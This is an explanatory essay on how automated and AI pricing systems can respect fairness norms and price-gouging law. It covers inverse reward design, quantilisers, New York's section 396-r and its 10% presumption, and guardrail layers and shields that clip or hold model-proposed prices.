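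The Caterer reports that Kirk Tanner, chief executive of the burger chain Wendy's, told investors in February 2024 that new digital menu boards would allow "dynamic pricing" from 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "price gouging plain and simple" (Rogelberg, 2024). Within two weeks of Tanner's remarks, Wendy's said it would not raise prices at busy times and that the boards could help it offer discounts at slow ones.

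No law was at issue in either case, and both companies backed away from the idea before putting it into practice. Both cases are famous because of the outcry, so they can't show how often sellers raise prices with demand and nobody objects.

Wendy's fallback shows how much presentation matters. Suppose a vending machine charges 75 cents on cool days and $1 on hot ones. The company could instead advertise $1 with 25 cents off in cool weather. Customers would pay the same, but the hot-day price would no longer look like a surcharge. Kahneman and colleagues predict that firms will prefer this approach, because customers resist the end of a discount less than an increase in the posted price.

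### Where the formula fails

The formula doesn't specify where r comes from. In one scenario, a grocery chain charges 5% more in the only town where it has no competitor, although its costs there are the same. If the chain has always charged more there, comparing its price with the last one would show no breach. But 76% of respondents called the practice unfair, presumably because they compared the town with the others. The reference can also depend on the customer. Many people apply one standard to a tenant renewing a lease and another to a new tenant, who has no claim to the previous tenant's rent. Software would therefore need a separate r for each customer and a rule for choosing between conflicting references.

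Withdrawn discounts create a loophole. When the car dealer ended a $200 discount, 42% of respondents objected, compared with 71% when the price rose to $200 above list, although buyers paid $200 more in both cases. If the battery shop's software uses the list price as r, the owner can set a list price of $11 and sell at $5 off on ordinary days. In an emergency, the software can then cancel the discount and charge $11, the price that would be most profitable if there were no limit. Setting r to the price people paid closes the loophole, but it makes the formula stricter than most respondents, who did not object when the car dealer ended the discount.

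The doll auctions differ only in who gets the money. When respondents were told that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the share who objected fell from 74% to 21%. The formula can account for this if it counts money the seller gives away as a cost. Buccafusco and colleagues found a similar effect when a supermarket promised to spend the extra profit on paid leave for workers affected by Covid-19. But only about a third of Swiss and Chinese respondents objected to the ordinary doll auction. Even in Canada, people don't mind when someone sells a house or a painting to the highest bidder, which Kahneman and colleagues attribute to the buyer's ability to resell it.

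Surge fares show that the norm can change. If r is a taxi app's base fare, every surge is a breach. But if passengers have paid double every Saturday night for years, they may now regard double as normal. Kahneman and colleagues expected this, writing that an unfair practice may spread slowly "until it evolves into a new norm". *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) was originally titled "Market Experience is a Reference Point in Judgments of Fairness". Unlike a statutory cap, this norm may eventually stop constraining a seller that keeps breaking it.

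### Inferring limits from past prices

The norm against exploiting a shortage is well known, so an owner can try to write it down, but customers may hold other norms that the owner has never thought about. Constraint inference is one way to find them. Software searches past decisions for profit that people consistently passed up and infers that a limit stopped them.

In the torch example, the shop could earn $3,000 in a blackout at $25, $5,400 at $40, $6,000 at $60 and $4,900 at $80. Suppose its records show that the manager charged $25 in both of the last two blackouts. The software might assume that a manager with no limit chooses more profitable prices more often, with

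probability of price p ∝ e^(π(p) / 1,000)

Such a manager would choose $25 only about 2.6% of the time. A manager who refused to go above $27.50 would choose it every time, since it is the only one of the four prices below that limit. Choosing $25 in each of two blackouts is therefore about 1,500 times as likely with the limit as without it.

Other obstacles can look like norms under this method. The manager may not have known how much people would pay. Before 1999, Coca-Cola's records would have shown the same price on hot and cool days, but perhaps only because the machines couldn't change it.

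Worse, the method can learn past injustice as a norm. Suppose a car dealer's salespeople always refused discounts to Black customers, even when a discount would have won a profitable sale. The records would show the dealer consistently passing up profit, which the software treats as evidence of a norm. It would infer a rule against giving Black customers discounts and keep enforcing it after the salespeople had left. As with sex in insurance pricing, deleting race from the data wouldn't reliably prevent this. Someone has to read the inferred limits and decide which ones should be kept.

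### Treating the objective as evidence

Inverse reward design treats an owner's instruction, such as "maximise profit", as evidence of what the owner wanted in the situations they had in mind. In other situations, the software stays uncertain about what the owner wants instead of following the instruction literally.

Suppose the owner of the torch shop was thinking only of ordinary weeks when giving the instruction. The owner may want only profit, or may also consider each dollar added to the usual $25 price as bad as losing $200. Both goals lead to a price of $25 in an ordinary week, so we can't tell from the instruction which goal the owner has, even though the two lead to different prices in a blackout.

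| Price in a blackout | Score if only profit matters | Score if increases also matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| $40 | 5,400 | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| $60 | 6,000 | −1,000 | 2,500 |
| $80 | 4,900 | −6,100 | −600 |

Software that assigns equal probability to the two goals and maximises the average score would charge $40. A more cautious program would maximise the worst-case score and charge $25. Both prices are better than $60, even though the owner never mentioned blackouts.

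However, someone still has to supply the list of possible goals. If every goal on it concerns only profit and stock levels, the software will charge $60 with complete confidence. The cautious version may also keep the old price when wholesale costs rise sharply in a situation the owner didn't foresee, losing money on every sale even though most customers would accept an increase. And the method tries to infer what the owner wants, which may differ from what customers consider fair. If the owner would happily charge $60 in a blackout, inferring the owner's goals correctly won't prevent that price.

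### Staying close to accepted prices

A quantiliser chooses actions without inferring the norm. It starts with a collection of actions that people have accepted, ranks them by profit and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action is more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole collection.

For example, the torch shop might collect 100 prices that local shops charged in earlier blackouts. Of these, 97 were between $24 and $30, two were $45 and one was $60. An optimiser that could choose any of these prices would charge $60 every time. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks at random from the ten most profitable, so it charges $60 10% of the time and more than $30 30% of the time. Prices above $30 are then ten times as common as they were among the local shops, but the quantiliser can't charge $80, because none of the collected prices was that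 high.

If the software draws a new price each day, there is a 96% chance that it will charge $60 at least once over a 30-day emergency. Drawing one price for the whole emergency keeps this risk from accumulating and avoids showing customers different prices. Old prices also become useless when costs change. If torches now cost the shop $30, almost every price in the collection loses money or only breaks even. Collecting past markups instead of past prices would let the shop pass on the increase.

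A quantiliser also copies any faults in the accepted prices. If local shops habitually charged more in immigrant neighbourhoods, the collection would include those prices, and the software would favour them wherever they were more profitable.

### Holding unusual prices for a person

The software can also hold any price that looks unusual until someone approves it. If the torch shop holds every increase of more than 10%, a manager will see the $60 price and can compare it with what is happening outside. This can catch a breach of a norm that nobody listed, but only if the price itself looks unusual.

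Some unfair prices don't look odd. The landlord who raised the rent by an extra $40 drew the strongest objection in the table, but $40 a month could pass as an ordinary increase. It was unfair because the landlord took advantage of a tenant who had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move. For a reviewer to catch this, the software would have to show which data had raised the price. In a pandemic, by contrast, so many prices are unusual that the reviewer may approve them without much thought.

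A language model could help choose which prices to hold. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes giving models the snow-shovel question along with a political outlook, from socialist to libertarian. Models with left-leaning outlooks always rated the increase to $20 as unfair or very unfair. The owner would therefore have to decide which outlook the model should adopt. The shovel question is also so well known that a model may be repeating the published result, in which case its answer would be weak evidence of how it would judge a new case.

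The reviewer may also disagree with customers. Ivester said publicly that charging more on a hot day was fair, so as a reviewer he would presumably have approved the machine's price. Customers would be better judges. Kahneman and colleagues surveyed only 157 people to find that 91% objected to the landlord's extra $40. A seller could run a survey of that size before trying a new kind of price, but should ask each person about only one price, because people who have just considered a $50 shovel may not mind one at $20.

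## Turning vague legal standards into code

Section 396-r of New York's General Business Law forbids "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market, but it sets no numerical limit. It is a standard, so someone has to judge afterwards whether a price was too high, whereas a rule such as California's 10% cap fixes the limit in advance. Uber settled how the standard would apply to its prices by agreeing on a formula with the attorney general, but most sellers have to interpret the wording themselves.

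### What section 396-r forbids

Under the text published by FindLaw, the disruption may be actual or "imminently threatened", and its causes include weather, power failures, strikes, war and drug shortages. The state can enforce the law without an official declaration of emergency, according to R Street Institute's *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025), a critique by a think tank that wants such laws repealed. A program therefore can't just wait for a declaration. Attorney General Letitia James may warn the public before a storm arrives, as *New York warns against price gouging during coastal storm* (2026) reported in September.

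A court decides whether a price is unconscionably excessive. It may consider the size of the excess, whether the seller used unfair leverage or unconscionable means, or both. The attorney general can make a prima facie case, which wins unless the seller answers it, by showing a "gross disparity" between the price and what the seller charged just before the disruption, or by showing that the price grossly exceeded what others in the area charged for similar goods. The seller can answer that the increase only preserved its earlier profit margin, or that costs outside its control went up. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation or three times the gross receipts for the goods, whichever is greater, and the court can order refunds.

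The leading case, *People v. Two Wheel Corp.* (1988), concerned a Long Island dealer that sold about 100 generators around the time of Hurricane Gloria in 1985, at 4% to 67% above its base prices. The dealer argued that the law covered only extremely large increases, and most of its own were below 30%. Chief Judge Wachtler, writing for New York's highest court, rejected this. He held that gouging is defined by the seller's use of the leverage the disaster gave it, "not some arbitrarily drawn line of excessiveness", and that a gross disparity is only a way of proving that use. The court upheld refunds even for the smallest increases because the sales were close together and employees' testimony pointed to the same motive throughout. The dealer said its freight charges had tripled, but it never showed how much this added to the cost of each generator.

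In a later case, a shop near Watertown charged $1,200 for a generator after an ice storm in January 1998, while other retailers in the area charged less than half that. An appeal court upheld the finding of gouging, according to the ruling published by FindLaw.

### The 10% presumption

A 2020 amendment gave the attorney general power to write detailed rules, and the first proposals followed in 2023, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York AG Proposes Rules to Strengthen Price Gouging Law* (2023). After another round of proposals in 2025, the attorney general finalised six rules on 28 January 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Understanding New York’s New Price-Gouging Rules*, summarises them for businesses:

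- The law now presumes that an increase of more than 10% during a disruption is a gross disparity.
- If a seller has more than 30% of the market for an essential product, any increase at all creates a presumption that it broke the law.
- A product that first appears during the disruption, such as a Covid test kit, may cost at most 10% more than a comparable product did beforehand, or the law presumes gouging.
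- Sellers can rebut these presumptions with evidence of higher costs, including labour, storage and distribution.

The attorney general also proposed a seventh rule, with examples of when bad weather counts as a disruption.

Under the current rules, a price increase above 10% makes the attorney general's case easier, but an increase below 10% can still be unlawful. A bill introduced in 2023 would have provided that a price within 10% of the seller's earlier one was not unconscionably excessive, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03079* (2023). The bill died in committee.

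The R Street Institute complains that the rules look precise while the attorney general keeps discretion over when to apply them. It also objects to a provision in the 2025 proposals that used the median as the earlier price, even for sellers whose prices change constantly. Suppose a hotel charges $150 from Sunday to Thursday and $250 on Fridays and Saturdays. Its median nightly price is $150, so if a storm arrives on a Saturday, its usual Saturday price is already 67% above the benchmark.

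### Who pays to give the law its content

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by when someone works out what the law requires and who bears the cost. With a rule, the lawmaker does most of this work once, before anyone acts. With a standard, each person who wants to comply has to predict what a court would decide, and the court has to do the work again if the case reaches it. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to use. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends under a rule, because it costs them less to find out what it requires.

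The more often people face the same decision, the stronger the case for a rule. If writing a rule costs R more than writing a standard, and each of n decisions costs a to check against the rule and b against the standard, the rule is cheaper overall when

n > R / (b − a)

Suppose a rule costs an extra $2 million to write, a lawyer charges $500 for an opinion on one price, and checking a price against the rule costs almost nothing. The savings on legal opinions cover the extra cost after 4,000 pricing decisions, which a marketplace that sets a million prices a day makes in under six minutes.

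A marketplace would write its own rule instead of buying a million legal opinions a day. Amazon seems to have done this. It told Newsday that it uses automated technology to find and remove "unreasonably priced offers", so it must have turned "unreasonably priced" into something software can test. But each seller that writes its own rule pays for it separately. If a thousand sellers each spend $200,000, they spend $200 million on rules when the state could have written one for $2 million, and no court has to accept any of the sellers' versions.

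Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be, so a rule can be complicated. That matters more for software than for people, because a program can check forty conditions as easily as one. A rule for pricing software can therefore include many exceptions, but someone has to think of them in advance. This is harder for disasters than for daily business, because prices change every minute, while a pandemic that creates a market for a new kind of test kit may come once in a lifetime.

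### A coded threshold and its mistakes

A shop might write the following test, to apply during a disruption:

allow p only if p ≤ max(1.1 × r, r + c − c₀) and p ≤ 1.5 × m

Here r is the shop's median price before the disruption, c₀ and c are the supplier's price then and now, and m is the median price of the same item at other local shops. The 1.1 comes from the attorney general's presumption. The programmer had to invent the 1.5, because the statute gives no figure for "grossly exceeded". That threshold would have caught the $1,200 generators in Watertown, which cost more than twice what other shops charged.

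The threshold blocks some lawful prices. Suppose a generator ordinarily costs the shop $400 and sells for $500. After a storm, the supplier's price stays the same, but the shop pays $100 per generator to truck more in overnight, so it wants to charge $600. The threshold caps the price at $550, but $600 is lawful if the shop can prove the trucking cost, because it still earns $100 on each generator.

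If the formula includes trucking, it must also specify how to divide the cost, an issue that has already led to a lawsuit. During the 1998 ice storm, a hardware store in Chazy found 54 generators across the state line in Vermont and sent a truck for them. According to R Street Institute, it sold 40 in advance at its ordinary markup and added the whole cost of the trip to the price of the other 14. The attorney general's office argued that the store should have spread the cost over all 54, and the state fined it. If the trip cost $1,400, that is $100 each for 14 generators or about $26 each for 54. With an ordinary price of $500, a program would have to cap the price of the last 14 at either $600 or $526, and the statute doesn't specify which.

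The threshold also allows some unlawful prices. If the same shop raises its generator price from $500 to $520 the night before a hurricane, with no change in costs, the increase is only 4%. The dealer in *Two Wheel* had to refund increases that small, but the court could infer the motive for them partly from larger increases made at the same time. A seller that raised every price by 4% would be harder to sue. Without a gross disparity, the attorney general would need other evidence of leverage, such as the seller's market share. Chazy's hardware store might have had the whole market or a small part of it, depending on whether the market was the town or the county.

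A program that checks only the price p would miss some breaches. The new rules also count high-pressure sales tactics, hiding the total price and refusing to honour an agreed price as unfair leverage or unconscionable means.

### From threshold to target

When the threshold binds, an optimiser charges exactly the highest price it allows, as the battery shop's did at $6.60. If the shop stocked a thousand products in similar demand, all their prices would rise by 10% on the same day. The Long Island dealer's increases varied from 4% to 67%, as one might expect when people set prices in a hurry.

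That pattern could help the attorney general. The optimiser's records would show that predicted demand rose, that costs didn't, and that the price went up as far as the threshold allowed. They would be more direct evidence that the shop used the leverage the storm gave it than the employees' testimony was in *Two Wheel*. Ryan advises businesses to align their prices with the 10% threshold and to keep detailed records of every price change, but a seller that does both may be creating evidence that can be used against it.

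The owner can leave a safety margin by setting the software's threshold lower. Using the two emergencies from the earlier battery calculations, where demand was 200 − 10p or 400 − 10p, the shop's daily profit would be:

| Largest increase allowed | Price | Profit, milder emergency | Profit, worse emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.60 | $616.40 | $1,536.40 |
| 7% | $6.42 | $600.24 | $1,484.24 |
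| 5% | $6.30 | $589.10 | $1,449.10 |
| None | $6.00 | $560.00 | $1,360.00 |

A margin of five percentage points costs $27.30 a day in the milder emergency and $87.30 in the worse one. It also protects the shop against small errors in its data. If the true ordinary price were $5.80, the 5% threshold would still be within the corrected cap of $6.38, but the 7% threshold wouldn't.

But $6.30 is just a lower target. If costs haven't changed, the only price that clearly avoids using the leverage the storm gives the shop is $6, which costs the shop $56.40 a day in the milder emergency. Kahneman and colleagues' principle of dual entitlement sets the same limit. For a shop that cares only about profit, $6 is better if charging $6.60 would add more than about 0.23 percentage points a day to its chance of a $25,000 penalty. In the worse emergency, the threshold is about 0.71 points.

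Safety margins can hurt customers too. If an owner worried about the law has the software block even increases that reflect higher costs, the shop may stop restocking. R Street Institute cites research finding that grocers froze egg prices during the pandemic while wholesale costs rose sharply, and that many cut promotions, limited sales or left shelves empty. It also cites a 2009 survey by South Carolina's attorney general, in which some petrol stations said they had closed after hurricanes instead of buying expensive fuel and risking prosecution. An owner can largely avoid this by keeping the cost term in the formula and applying the safety margin only to increases that higher costs don't explain.

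### A directive for every case

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Casey and Niblett predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering every possible situation. When someone faced a legal choice, the machine would send them the command that applied, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the circumstances as a standard. In Kaplow's terms, the cost of working out the law's content in advance would fall enough for the state to do it for every case.

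Chazy's hardware store, which learned the state's view from a lawsuit, would have benefited. Before the truck left, it might have received a message that it could charge up to $526 for each of the 54 generators, and it could then have decided whether the trip was worthwhile.

But the machine's designer would have to decide between $526 and $600 in advance, without hearing from the store or the state. More data wouldn't settle the matter, because the two disagreed about what was fair. A faulty directive could also give every shop in the state the wrong price on the same night, whereas a judge who misreads a freight bill harms one shop.

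In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) raises a broader objection. He imagines a red-light camera that issues a fine nobody can appeal and takes the money straight from the driver's bank account. This only moves responsibility from judges and officials to the people who wrote the code, though it might look free of human bias. Pasquale argues that a person must answer for each legal judgment and explain it in words others can dispute. He also thinks the flexibility of legal language is useful, because people need room to improvise when a situation changes.

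Courts sometimes protect that flexibility deliberately. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes cases in which the US Supreme Court set a standard and then forbade lower courts to develop more specific rules for applying it. The court's refusal to set a fixed threshold in *Two Wheel* had a similar effect. The attorney general's 10% figure restores a threshold, but only as a presumption, so a seller can still contest it.

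### Rules as code

A less ambitious approach, often called rules as code, is to write existing law in a form that computers can run. It has worked best where the law and the facts are both clear. Pasquale cites TurboTax, which turns American tax law into a series of questions and has saved taxpayers many hours. ExpungeMaryland automates much of the work of sealing a criminal record in simple cases, which helps people who can't afford a lawyer. Pasquale does not object to a chatbot that issues fishing licences.

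Harder cases have gone less well. Pasquale finds that such programs can mislead people about their rights and that the terms of service prevent users from claiming compensation. Tax software also depends on its makers' reading of the law, which they have to interpret before they can code it. Legislatures could remove that step by writing tax law as code.

Parts of section 396-r would suit this treatment. The state could publish an official program that calculates the earlier price, applies the 10% presumption and lists which costs count. Sellers would then all make the same calculation, without each having to pay for their own version. The program couldn't determine whether a seller had used unfair leverage, so a price that passed it might still be unlawful. Pasquale favours this kind of software, which helps people with legal work without replacing their judgment.

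### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists who study contracts are familiar with the gap between a coded threshold and the law behind it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective a designer gives a machine with the contract an employer gives a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's actions and reward in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers face the same obstacles, so errors in a machine's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

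They give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean it to require delivery if a hurricane wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten. Contracts like this work because customs and courts supply the missing terms. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, expecting a court to fill it later with better information. New York's legislature did much the same when it left "unconscionably excessive" for judges to interpret.

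An employee told to "get the best price you can for these torches" will probably understand that this doesn't include breaking the law during a blackout, but an optimiser has only its formula. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into machines that can fill such gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding laws and customs imply. This is harder than adding constraints one at a time, because the machine would have to identify limits that its owner never mentioned. It would also have to be designed to follow them. A machine that could interpret section 396-r perfectly but still scored prices only by profit could use that ability to find the increases least likely to attract a lawsuit.

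### Asking a language model

A language model could help fill these gaps because it can read the statute, the cases and a description of the situation. It could handle questions that are hard to code, such as whether a product is vital. The generator dealer in *Two Wheel* argued that its products weren't vital, but the court disagreed, partly because one customer needed a generator to run a breathing device for a child with asthma. A fixed list of essential goods might leave out a battery-powered fan, whereas a language model could treat it as vital in a heatwave and as a convenience in cool weather.

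It would also change Kaplow's cost comparison. If a model can assess a price for one cent, a million assessments cost $10,000, compared with $500 million at a lawyer's rates. A seller could reduce the cost further by checking only prices that had risen by more than the seller's costs. Applying a standard to each price would then be affordable, at least for large sellers. But the model would only be predicting what a court might decide, and the seller would still be liable if the model wrongly predicted that a price was legal.

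The accuracy of these predictions is hard to measure because so few cases have been decided. R Street Institute reports that New York's attorney general received more than 3,000 gouging complaints in late 2005 and brought formal charges in just 15. A model that classified every one of those prices as lawful would match the attorney general's charging decisions about 99.5% of the time but miss every case that led to charges. A useful test would therefore report missed violations and false alarms separately. It would also need unpublished cases, since a model may reproduce the outcome of *Two Wheel* from its training data. The number of charges may also reflect the attorney general's resources as much as the number of sellers who broke the law.

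An owner who tells a pricing model to "never charge an unconscionably excessive price" can't assume that the instruction will work. In the experiments on collusion, similar instructions lowered prices with some models and raised them with another. A model that only reviews prices proposed by another system doesn't have to balance the law against a profit goal, and the owner can check its written reasons. If the attorney general challenges the $600 generator, though, the shop will still need the trucking invoice, because the statute lets a seller answer with evidence about its margin or costs, and the model's opinion isn't evidence of either.

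## Guardrail layers around pricing models

After turning a limit into a test that software can run, a seller can put the test in a guardrail layer, a set of checks outside the pricing model that clip, block or hold its prices before customers see them. The layer can also catch prices that are legal but make no sense.

### Two repricing failures

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

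The two booksellers offering new copies had each tied their price to the other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged 127% of profnath's. The exact multiplier was 1.270589, as Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* reports. Presumably profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it needed to charge more. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they multiply the price in every round by

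0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Ten more rounds from the prices Eisen's colleague saw take bordeebook's price to about $23.7 million. It peaked there on 18 April, when profnath noticed. A $100 ceiling in profnath's software would have capped both sellers' prices, profnath's at $100 and bordeebook's at $127.06.

Some sellers on Amazon's British site used a tool called RepricerExpress to keep their prices competitive. For an hour on the evening of 12 December 2014, a fault in the tool put their goods on sale at minimum prices, in some cases a penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The tool's website had called it "risk free and safe in every way". One video-games shop had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) puts the largest losses at up to $30,000, although Amazon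 said it cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). A price floor set at what each item had cost the seller would have blocked the penny sales, but it would have had to run outside RepricerExpress, because a floor inside the faulty tool might have failed too.

### The checks in order

A typical layer starts with price floors and ceilings, and the owner must choose what happens when a price crosses one. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, a 2026 experiment with repricing rules like those sold to online merchants, the options are to charge the maximum, charge the minimum or keep the current price. If the fly book had had a ceiling, charging the maximum would have ended the price spiral, while dropping to the minimum would have restarted it.

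Another guardrail limits how fast a price can change. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that sets discounts for about 200,000 products a day on Tao Factory, a marketplace run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Each price must stay between 50% and 100% of the list price, and that percentage may move by at most 20 points a day. If the model proposes anything else, the software substitutes the nearest allowed discount. Twenty points can be a large change, since a price that goes from 50% to 70% of the list price has risen by 40%. A limit on daily changes also needs a price ceiling, because a price that rises by 20% a day is 237 times as high after 30 days.

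Margin and legal checks need data from outside the model, such as a supplier's invoice or a feed of emergency declarations. Consistency checks compare products with each other. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026) describes software with "price ladders", which keep sensible gaps between the prices of different pack sizes. PepsiCo builds these ladders into the optimiser, along with bounds on margins and sales, so the software can take them into account when it sets all the other prices.

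The layer then holds doubtful prices for a person to review. Ikeda (2024), in *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization*, notes that staff remain responsible for prices and may distrust a system that suggests prices far from those they used to charge. But if the layer holds too many prices, the reviewers can't keep up. *SolarChain-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated energy markets, deals with this by giving its reviewer, a language model, a limited budget for minor warnings. Serious warnings always lead to a review, even after the budget runs out. A shop could treat a price above the legal cap as serious and an odd but lawful one as minor.

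The log should record the price the model proposed, the price the shop charged and the rule that changed it. A stop switch lets someone turn the model off, as Airbnb did with Smart Pricing in two Californian counties after the 2025 fires. The switch should restore the last approved prices, because one that only froze current prices would have left the British sellers' stock on sale for a penny.

### Clipping and optimising within a limit

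Clipping a price after the model has chosen it can give a different result from telling the model about the limit. Suppose a website rents out a thriller at price p₁ and a comedy at price p₂. The films cost nothing to supply, and daily rentals are

thriller: 10 − 2p₁ + p₂

comedy: 10 − 2p₂ + p₁

When one film's price rises, some customers switch to the other. The most profitable price is $5 for each, which brings in $50. Suppose the thriller may not cost more than $3.

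| Method | Thriller | Comedy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the thriller's price afterwards | 9 rentals at $3 | 3 rentals at $5 | $42 |
| Optimise both prices within the cap | 8 rentals at $3 | 5 rentals at $4 | $44 |

At $3, the thriller takes customers from the comedy. An optimiser that includes the cap as a constraint wins some of them back by lowering the comedy's price to $4, whereas the guardrail leaves it at $5. Both methods satisfy the cap, but optimising within it earns more and makes the comedy cheaper.

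Schaller and Boyd (2025) show in *A Note on Optimal Product Pricing* that clipping gives the best prices in their demand model when each product's sales depend only on its own price and each price has its own limits. For other cases, they put the limits inside the optimiser. These limits can include rules that link products, such as requiring one price to be at least 10% above another.

Including a cap as a constraint in the optimiser doesn't always benefit customers. Suppose the products are a printer and its ink, so that a higher price for either reduces sales of both. Demand is 10 − 2p₁ − p₂ for the printer and 10 − 2p₂ − p₁ for the ink, again with no costs, and the best price for each is about $1.67. If the printer is capped at $1, an optimiser that includes the cap raises the price of ink to $2, which is an example of displacement. Clipping leaves the ink at $1.67, at least until the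 model is updated with later sales data showing that a higher price would earn more.

### How a guardrail can mislead the model

In the milder emergency from the battery example, the software proposes $11 and a guardrail lowers the price to the legal cap of $6.60. The shop sells 134 packs. If the log records only the proposed price, the software will be trained on data showing 134 sales at $11, although only 90 people would have bought at that price. Even if it is correctly programmed with a loss of ten sales for each extra dollar, it will propose $13.20 the next day, and its proposals will then climb towards $15.40.

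No one pays those prices while the cap is in force. But if the cap ends while demand is still high, the shop will charge $15.40 and earn $616.40, the same as under the cap, when it could earn $810 by charging $11. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of similar safety layers, recommends training the software on the action the layer took. Here that means recording sales against $6.60.

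If the shop charges $6.60 every day, even correct records don't show how customers would respond to other prices. PepsiCo has a similar problem because its base prices rarely change. Llenas and colleagues deal with it by pooling data from products that share a brand, pack size, flavour or retailer.

A pricing system can also withhold a recommendation when its data are too weak. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) describes such a system for manufacturers, which set list prices but let shopkeepers set shelf prices. Past sales data therefore reflect both customers' reactions and shopkeepers' decisions. The system passed 10 of the 30 checks its developers had registered in advance and failed 19, so deciding when to withhold a price is hard.

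### Conflicting rules and loosened limits

When rules conflict, the order in which the software applies them can determine which one it breaks. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) put a guardrail around language models that set prices in a simulated market. The guardrail applied a floor at cost, then a 15% limit on the change since the previous round, then a range of $1.00 to $2.50. This order worked because the cost was always $1. If the cost rose to $1.50 while the price was $1.20, the floor would raise the price to $1.50, but the change limit would then lower it to $1.38, which is below cost.

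An owner can avoid some conflicts by ranking the rules, so that a legal cap overrides a preference for gradual changes. Ranking doesn't help when two binding rules leave no permitted price, as when the batteries' cost rose above the cap.

A ceiling meant to catch faults can become the usual price, as a legal cap can. If the battery shop's only limit were a $10 ceiling for glitches, its software would charge $10 throughout the milder emergency, and staff might assume that price had been approved. The owner can watch for this by counting how many prices equal a bound. An owner can also design the bounds to push prices in one direction, as the US government alleged RealPage had done.

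Staff may also loosen a rule that costs them revenue. PepsiCo keeps its business rules in configuration files, which business users can edit without a developer. This is convenient for commercial rules, such as keeping a small pack under $1.99, but it would be risky for a legal cap because the people editing the file may have revenue targets. A company can reduce this risk by keeping legal limits in a separate file that only the legal department can change, and by logging every edit.

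### Shielding and its guarantees

The main strength of a guardrail layer is that it holds whatever the model has learned, unlike a penalty inside the objective. Nobody can read the 30 billion parameters of Alibaba's pricing model to find out what it will charge, but an auditor can test the two short inequalities in its guardrail with a few thousand invented prices. The guardrail also keeps working if Alibaba replaces the model.

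*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a guardrail, called a "shield", for software that learns by trial and error. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It interferes only when an action could lead to a breach, and its safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works.

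Clipping is a simple way to replace an unsafe action. Giving the learner a list of allowed actions is closer to optimising within the limit. If the film website's software could choose only prices up to $3 for the thriller, it could learn to charge $4 for the comedy. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that supplies such a list at every step of training.

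A shield can also block actions that are allowed now but could make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose a contract forbids the battery shop to cut a price by more than 20% a day, and a $6.60 emergency cap could begin any morning. A price of $10 is lawful today, but the shop could cut it only to $8 tomorrow. A shield would therefore keep the price at or below $8.25, from which a 20% cut reaches $6.60, while a guardrail that checked only today's rules would allow $10.

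A shield that plans like this needs a model of what might happen next, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that model. The shield needs such a model to enforce a limit that depends on who buys, but not to enforce a simple price cap.

Some limits apply to the probability of an outcome, which makes them harder to guarantee. Suppose a shop must keep its chance of selling out of batteries at or below 50%. Tomorrow will bring either a storm or a heatwave, with equal probability, and the batteries would sell out at half price in either case. The shop can safely plan a half-price sale for a storm or for a heatwave, but not for both. A shield whose only input is the actual weather, not the shop's plan, has to block the sale in one kind of weather, so it will interfere with one of the two safe plans.

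In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use an example with this structure to prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some safe plans. They also show that a common type of shield, which judges the risk of each action separately, doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

### Checks around AI agents that set prices

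Many of the guardrails described for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 protect the seller more than the customer. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a fixed program that checks the prices proposed by language models negotiating sales. It sends a proposal back for revision if the price is below the seller's minimum, missing or garbled. Alibaba's limit on discounts protects its return on investment, but its system also gives shoppers some protection because it doesn't use their individual profiles and can't charge more than the list price.

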